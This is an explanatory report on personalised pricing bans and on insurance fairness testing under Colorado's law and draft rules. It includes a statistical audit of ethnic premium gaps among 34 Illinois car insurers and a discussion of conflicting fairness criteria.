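Economists who oppose a ban argue that a seller with imperfect data may lower prices for people who would otherwise not buy. Suppose ten customers would pay up to $300 for a service that costs nothing to provide, and ten others would pay up to $100. A seller that must choose one price charges $300, so only the first ten buy, and they gain nothing because they pay the most they would accept. If the seller has data that separate six of the $300 customers from everyone else, it charges those six $300 and the other 14 $100, because it earns more by selling to all 14 at $100 than to four of them at $300. All 20 now buy, and four of the $300 customers save $200 each.

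With perfect data, a seller would charge every customer the most they would pay, leaving them no surplus. The Sling, a publication on economics and competition policy, objects that customers charged this much are no better off for being able to buy. CCIA, a technology industry association, replies that real sellers know far less, and that price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes. With its pricing model, ZipRecruiter earned only 30 per cent of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge, so customers kept much of their surplus.

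Advocates of a ban also want customers to be able to compare prices without a seller assessing them first. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that shoppers used to be "essentially anonymous when the price is set". A ban would protect that anonymity even when a personal price was low.

Business groups object that New York's bill would also forbid personal discounts. The Business Council of New York State's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), written about an earlier version of the bill, accepts a ban on charging individuals more than the standard price but not a ban on charging them less. A ban only on higher prices would be easy to avoid, because ZipRecruiter could have advertised $499 to everyone and called each lower price a discount.

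Clark's *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office disputes the council's reading of the bill. The final text allows discounts for loyalty scheme members, for groups such as veterans, and for past purchases from the same seller, if the seller discloses the terms and applies them uniformly. It would still forbid discounts based on someone's browsing history or estimated income, so the council's objection is partly right.

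Dubé and Misra warn that restricting data can leave customers worse off. They calculated the effect of 62 combinations of the information ZipRecruiter could have used. Total customer surplus was higher when ZipRecruiter used all six types of information than under some narrower combinations, but every combination gave customers less surplus than a single price of $327 would have. These results are a stronger argument against partial restrictions on data than against a ban, although a ban would raise the price for most of ZipRecruiter's customers.

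## Colorado's duty to test, and an audit of 34 Illinois car insurers

Most of the rules described so far forbid a rating factor, a kind of data or a way of setting prices. A state can instead let insurers use the data but require them to test how the resulting prices affect different ethnic groups. Colorado chose this approach in 2021, but by June 2026 it had not told insurers which test to run. An audit of car insurance quotes in Illinois suggests what such a test might find and how much the result depends on the test's design.

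### What the 2021 law requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* covers external consumer data, which insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting information. The bill's examples include credit scores, purchasing habits, location, education and occupation. The law applies to marketing and claims handling as well as pricing.

Under Colorado's law, using such data is unfair discrimination if the data correlate with a protected attribute, their use harms the group disproportionately, and the harm "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs. For example, if purchasing data raised Hispanic customers' premiums by 20 per cent on average, but those customers cost only 12 per cent more to insure, the other 8 points could be unfair discrimination even if the insurer never intended them. The NCOIL model act would require intent. Colorado's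 law does not define how large the excess must be to count as unreasonable.

Colorado's law requires the insurance commissioner to write testing rules for each type of insurance. Insurers do not have to ask customers about their ethnicity, and what they file under the law is confidential. The commissioner may publish the data only in aggregated or anonymous form, unless the insurer agrees to release more.

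Colorado's regulation for life insurers took effect in November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to private car insurance and health plans from 15 October 2025, but not to home insurance. Insurers that use external data must keep an inventory of their data and models, put the board or a board committee in charge of oversight, and take responsibility for models they buy from vendors. External data include credit scores and telematics for car insurers, but exclude medical records for health plans. The ACA already keeps consumer data out of individual and small-group premiums, so for those plans the rule matters more in marketing and claims decisions than in pricing.

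The law protects nine attributes, including sex, religion and disability, but the regulation requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race.

### How the draft test would work

In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft test for life insurers, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. Insurers rarely record ethnicity, so the draft would make them estimate it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines a person's first name, surname and address. Suppose half the people with a customer's surname are Black and half are white. If Black people with that surname are three times as likely as white people with it to live in the customer's area, the probability that the customer is Black rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If the customer's first name is also twice as common among Black people as among white people, the probability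 rises to 86 per cent.

The insurer would then compare Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white ones. It could allow for age, gender, tobacco use, the type of policy and the amount of cover. It would have to investigate if a difference was statistically significant and either approval rates differed by at least five percentage points or a group's premium per $1,000 of cover was at least 5 per cent above the average. If the average is $2.00 per $1,000, 5 per cent is 10 cents, or $50 on a $500,000 policy.

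To investigate, the insurer would run two regressions, one with estimated ethnicity and one without, and compare the coefficient of each external variable. If a coefficient differed at all, that variable would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer would have to correct the problem. This seems too strict, because adding a variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients slightly.

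The earlier steps may be too lenient. An insurer with few Black customers could charge them 10 per cent more and stop testing because the difference was not statistically significant. Errors in the ethnicity estimates could also hide a gap. If two groups are equally large and a random 10 per cent of the labels in each are wrong, a true gap of 6 per cent appears as 4.8 per cent, which is below the threshold. But BIFSG is more likely to misclassify a Black customer as white in a mostly white area, so its errors are not random. If the insurer also prices by area, such errors could make the gap between ethnic groups look larger than it is.

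### Where the duty to test stood in late 2026

A life insurers' association presented its own version of the draft in June 2024. The division was still considering the testing standards in September 2025 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). In June 2026 it reissued a bulletin that excuses life, car and health insurers from describing their tests in annual reports until it adopts standards (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*). Car insurers and health plans therefore did not have to describe any tests in their first compliance reports, due on 1 July 2026.

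The regulation requires insurers to correct unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", so this duty also has no practical effect yet. Insurers must still comply with the law's general ban on unfair discrimination and the regulation's other requirements. A broader Colorado law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). It covers insurance decisions and replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, but it does not replace the 2021 insurance law.

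Connecticut has also proposed ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). New York's guidance dates from 2024, and the version proposed that January asked insurers to identify which variables cause differences between protected groups and others, and to show that their data do not act as proxies for protected attributes (Huang and Hooker, 2026, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*).

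The New York proposal offered several measures but did not specify which to use. Suppose an insurer approves 90 per cent of white applicants and 72 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.80, which would just satisfy a common rule of thumb in US employment law, but the odds of refusal are 3.5 times as high for Black applicants. The proposal also let insurers decide whether to compare raw outcomes or outcomes adjusted for risk.

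The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals in life or health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. High-risk systems carry additional legal duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That could help insurers test for ethnic differences. The act does not set a premium gap at which a model fails.

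### Two tests of a premium

Huang and Hooker argue that the tests in Colorado's draft correspond to two fairness criteria, although the draft names neither. One is conditional demographic parity, the requirement that groups pay the same on average once legitimate risk factors are held equal. To test it, an auditor can fit this regression:

log *P* = *μ* + *β* × *A* + *γ* × *X* + *r*

Here *P* is the premium, *A* is 1 for the protected group and 0 for everyone else, *X* is the legitimate risk factors, and *r* is what the regression leaves unexplained. The protected group pays *e* to the power *β* times as much as others with the same risk factors, so if *β* is 0.18, it pays about 20 per cent more. Regulators generally test only whether average prices match. The strict form of the criterion requires the whole spread of prices to match, so it fails if half of one group pays 400 and half pays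 600 while everyone in the other pays 500.

The other criterion is the absence of proxy discrimination. Let *φ* be the coefficient of a suspected proxy *W* when the regression omits the protected attribute *A*, and *φ*′ its coefficient when the regression includes *A*. If *φ*′ differs from *φ*, *W* was absorbing part of the effect of *A*. Huang and Hooker flag a variable if the change is statistically significant and exceeds 10 per cent of *φ*.

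Pope and Sydnor's correction relies on the same comparison, which the FTC also applied to credit scores. The FTC's regressions predicted claims, whereas Colorado's draft and Huang and Hooker's test use the insurer's decisions or prices. In the health example where smoking adds 300 to costs, a regression of claims on smoking gives a coefficient of 540, which falls to 300 when the auditor adds sex. If the insurer leaves sex out of its pricing, a regression of premiums gives 540 with or without sex, because the premium depends only on smoking. The test would therefore miss a proxy effect of 240. When the outcome is a premium, the coefficient changes only if the auditor's regression fails to capture the whole pricing rule.

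### Why ordinary standard errors fail

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the study on a new sample. The ordinary formula assumes that the unexplained part *r* is random noise that is equally large for everyone. This can be reasonable for claims, since two identical drivers may have different luck. But an insurer's pricing model normally gives the same quote for the same details, so the unexplained part consists of pricing rules that the auditor's regression has missed, such as a surcharge for certain districts. These rules may affect one group more than another.

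Suppose an auditor compares the average premium in 104 minority zip codes with the average in 819 others. If the standard deviation of premiums is $100 in the minority areas and $50 elsewhere, the standard error of the difference is $10, but the ordinary formula gives $6. If the standard deviations are swapped, the correct figure is $6 and the formula gives $10. The formula can err in either direction, so an auditor can't correct it by always adding a safety margin.

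Huang and Hooker recommend a "sandwich" estimator, which statisticians have used since 1980 for data with unequal noise. It accounts for the size of the unexplained part of each observation. It still treats the observations as a random sample from a larger population. That assumption fits invented drivers drawn at random by an auditor better than it fits a fixed list of zip codes.

The comparison of coefficients needs another correction, because both estimates come from the same premiums and usually move together. The variance of the change is:

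Var(*φ* − *φ*′) = Var(*φ*) + Var(*φ*′) − 2 × Cov(*φ*, *φ*′)

Huang and Hooker describe leaving out the last term, the covariance, as standard practice. If both coefficients have a standard error of 10 and their correlation is 0.99, the correct standard error of the change is the square root of 100 + 100 − 198, or 1.4. Without the covariance it is 14.1, so a change of 5 looks like chance even though it is more than three times the correct standard error. This mistake would not affect Colorado's draft, which counts any change in a coefficient, statistically significant or not.

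### Who has to prove what

Conventional tests also put the burden of proof on the regulator, since a model passes unless the data establish a gap. Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation in which the insurer has to show that any gap is acceptably small. The insurer passes if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies within the permitted range and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval lies only partly within the range, the auditor needs more data.

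If the regulator tolerates a gap of $18, an insurer whose confidence interval for the gap runs from $5 to $15 passes, although a conventional test would report a significant difference. An insurer whose interval runs from −$10 to $30 would pass a conventional test, but its result under this test is inconclusive. An insurer could therefore no longer pass just because it has too few minority customers to measure the gap.

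### Car insurance quotes in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied these methods to data that Larson, Angwin and colleagues had collected for their 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports investigation, *Minority neighborhoods pay higher car insurance premiums than white areas with the same risk*. The investigation used quotes from 34 Illinois insurers in 923 zip codes. Every quote was for a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry, and only her address varied.

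The average annual liability premium was $482 in the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, compared with $356 elsewhere. Premiums differed by 35.5 per cent, but average claims costs per insured vehicle differed by only 11.6 per cent, according to the state's figures.

The audit adjusted for this measure of local risk and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. An insurer passed only if its premiums in minority and other areas differed by no more than $18.51, which was 5 per cent of the average premium, and if the ratio between them was between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 failed, charging between $34 and $158 more a year in minority areas at comparable risk. Half of the insurers met the ratio test and failed only the 5 per cent test. Geico Casualty, for example, charged 17 per cent more in minority areas, which the ratio test alone would have allowed.

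The corrected standard errors for these gaps ranged from 31 per cent below the ordinary ones to 78 per cent above. The correction did not change the verdicts, because the gaps were large enough to be detected with ordinary standard errors too.

The result of the proxy test depended on the formula for the standard errors. The researchers could examine only one variable, local risk. None of the 34 changes was statistically significant when they treated the two coefficients as independent, but when they included the covariance, the standard errors fell by 92 per cent on average and all 34 became significant, 16 of them above the 10 per cent threshold. The table shows six of the insurers.

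| Insurer | Premium gap per year | Change in the coefficient of local risk | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 22.2% | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group | $120 | 9.3% | No |
| Geico Indemnity | $70 | 10.2% | Yes |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison | $34 | 7.8% | No |

The proxy test adds less than these results suggest. The change in the coefficient always equals the gap from the parity test, in logarithms, multiplied by a number that measures how closely minority areas coincide with high local risk. That number is the same for every insurer because they all quoted for the same zip codes, and it is about 0.092, based on the published figures. For Metropolitan Group, the change is 0.280 × 0.092, or 0.026. For USAA Casualty, it is 0.090 × 0.092, or 0.008. Because all 34 insurers had failed the parity test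 by a wide margin, significant changes for all 34 were to be expected.

The threshold can also mislead, because it measures the change relative to the original coefficient. Metropolitan Group's premiums rose fairly strongly with local risk (a coefficient of about 0.28), so a change of 0.026 fell just below 10 per cent. USAA Casualty's coefficient was only about 0.07, so a change of 0.008 exceeded the threshold. The test therefore flagged USAA Casualty, which had a $35 gap, but not Metropolitan Group, which had a $120 gap. A regulator looking for the insurers that charge minority areas most would do better to use the parity test.

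### How far the Illinois gaps can be trusted

Insurers disputed ProPublica's study when it appeared. The Insurance Information Institute objected that average claims across the whole market are a poor measure of what each company's own customers cost. Errors in that measure could create an apparent gap where none exists. If claims were really 30 per cent higher in minority areas but the state's figures showed a difference of only 12 per cent, an insurer that priced exactly in line with its claims would appear to overcharge those areas by 16 per cent.

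The coefficients partly support this objection. A coefficient of 0.28 means premiums were about 2.8 per cent higher where recorded claims costs were 10 per cent higher. If the state's figures measured the insurers' risk well, premiums based on cost should have risen much more. The figures also covered 2012 to 2014, while the quotes came from 2017.

But the same driver in the same areas faced a gap of 9 per cent at one insurer and 43 per cent at another. A single flaw in the risk measure cannot explain this variation, though differences between the insurers' customers might explain part of it.

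The audit also lacks data on individuals. It classifies zip codes by the make-up of their population, so it cannot show whether a Black driver pays more than a white neighbour. The quotes are for one hypothetical driver, and the gaps may differ in size for young drivers or people with poor credit. Huang and Hooker present the results to illustrate their method, not to judge any company. A regulator could answer most of these objections by repeating the audit with insurers' own claims data and a representative set of customers.

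### Criteria that cannot all be met

Better data would not settle which criterion to use. The health insurance example shows how the criteria conflict. In that example, smoking adds 300 to costs, women cost 400 more than men, and women make up 80 per cent of smokers. The table compares four ways to set the premium.

| How the insurer sets the premium | Women's and men's average premiums | Same premium for women and men with the same smoking status? | Surcharge for smoking | Do women and men who pay the same premium cost the same? |
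|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | 1,440 and 860 | No | 300 | Yes |
| Leaves sex out | 1,312 and 988 | Yes | 540 | No |
| Discrimination-free price | 1,240 and 1,060 | Yes | 300 | No |
| One price for everyone | 1,150 and 1,150 | Yes | 0 | No |

If smoking counts as a legitimate factor, a premium that leaves sex out fully satisfies conditional demographic parity, but its smoking surcharge still includes the proxy effect of 240. Lindholm and colleagues' discrimination-free price removes that effect, but women's and men's average premiums still differ. Only the single price makes the averages equal, and it does not reflect a real difference in cost.

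The last column shows the criterion used in the audit of the online lender's returns, which tested whether borrowers of different ethnicity repaid as well as their rates implied. In this example, only a premium that openly uses sex meets that criterion, and EU law forbids that premium. Researchers have proved that several common criteria are incompatible unless the groups have the same underlying risk, so a regulator has to choose between them.

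The parity test also depends on which risk factors the regulator accepts as legitimate. If the regulator rejected smoking, even the discrimination-free price would fail, because women pay 180 more on average. In Illinois, an insurer could ask the auditor to control for its own pricing territories. If their boundaries followed the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods, the gap might disappear from the regression even though no driver's premium had changed.

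### A fair cost estimate and an unfair price

The prices in the table assume that the insurer charges what it expects to pay out. Huang and Shimao's *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2025) and a related paper with Khern-am nuai, *Do fair algorithms improve welfare?* (2025), examine what happens when the insurer also considers demand. Huang and Hooker summarise the results as showing that a fairness rule for the cost model does not necessarily produce fair prices, because customers' reactions and price optimisation can undo its effect.

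An insurer whose cost model predicts the same claims for two ethnic groups can charge one group more on average if more people in that group rarely compare prices, like the lender in the earlier example. A regulator that examined only the cost model would miss this gap, but a parity test of the final premiums would detect it. This is a good reason to test what customers pay, as Colorado's draft would do for life insurance.

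Testing prices may also change how insurers behave. Huang and Hooker cite research finding that companies invest less in accurate models when they expect to have to equalise outcomes between groups, sometimes where accuracy would help most. An insurer could narrow a gap between groups by predicting everyone's claims less accurately, and a test that measured only parity would show this as an improvement.
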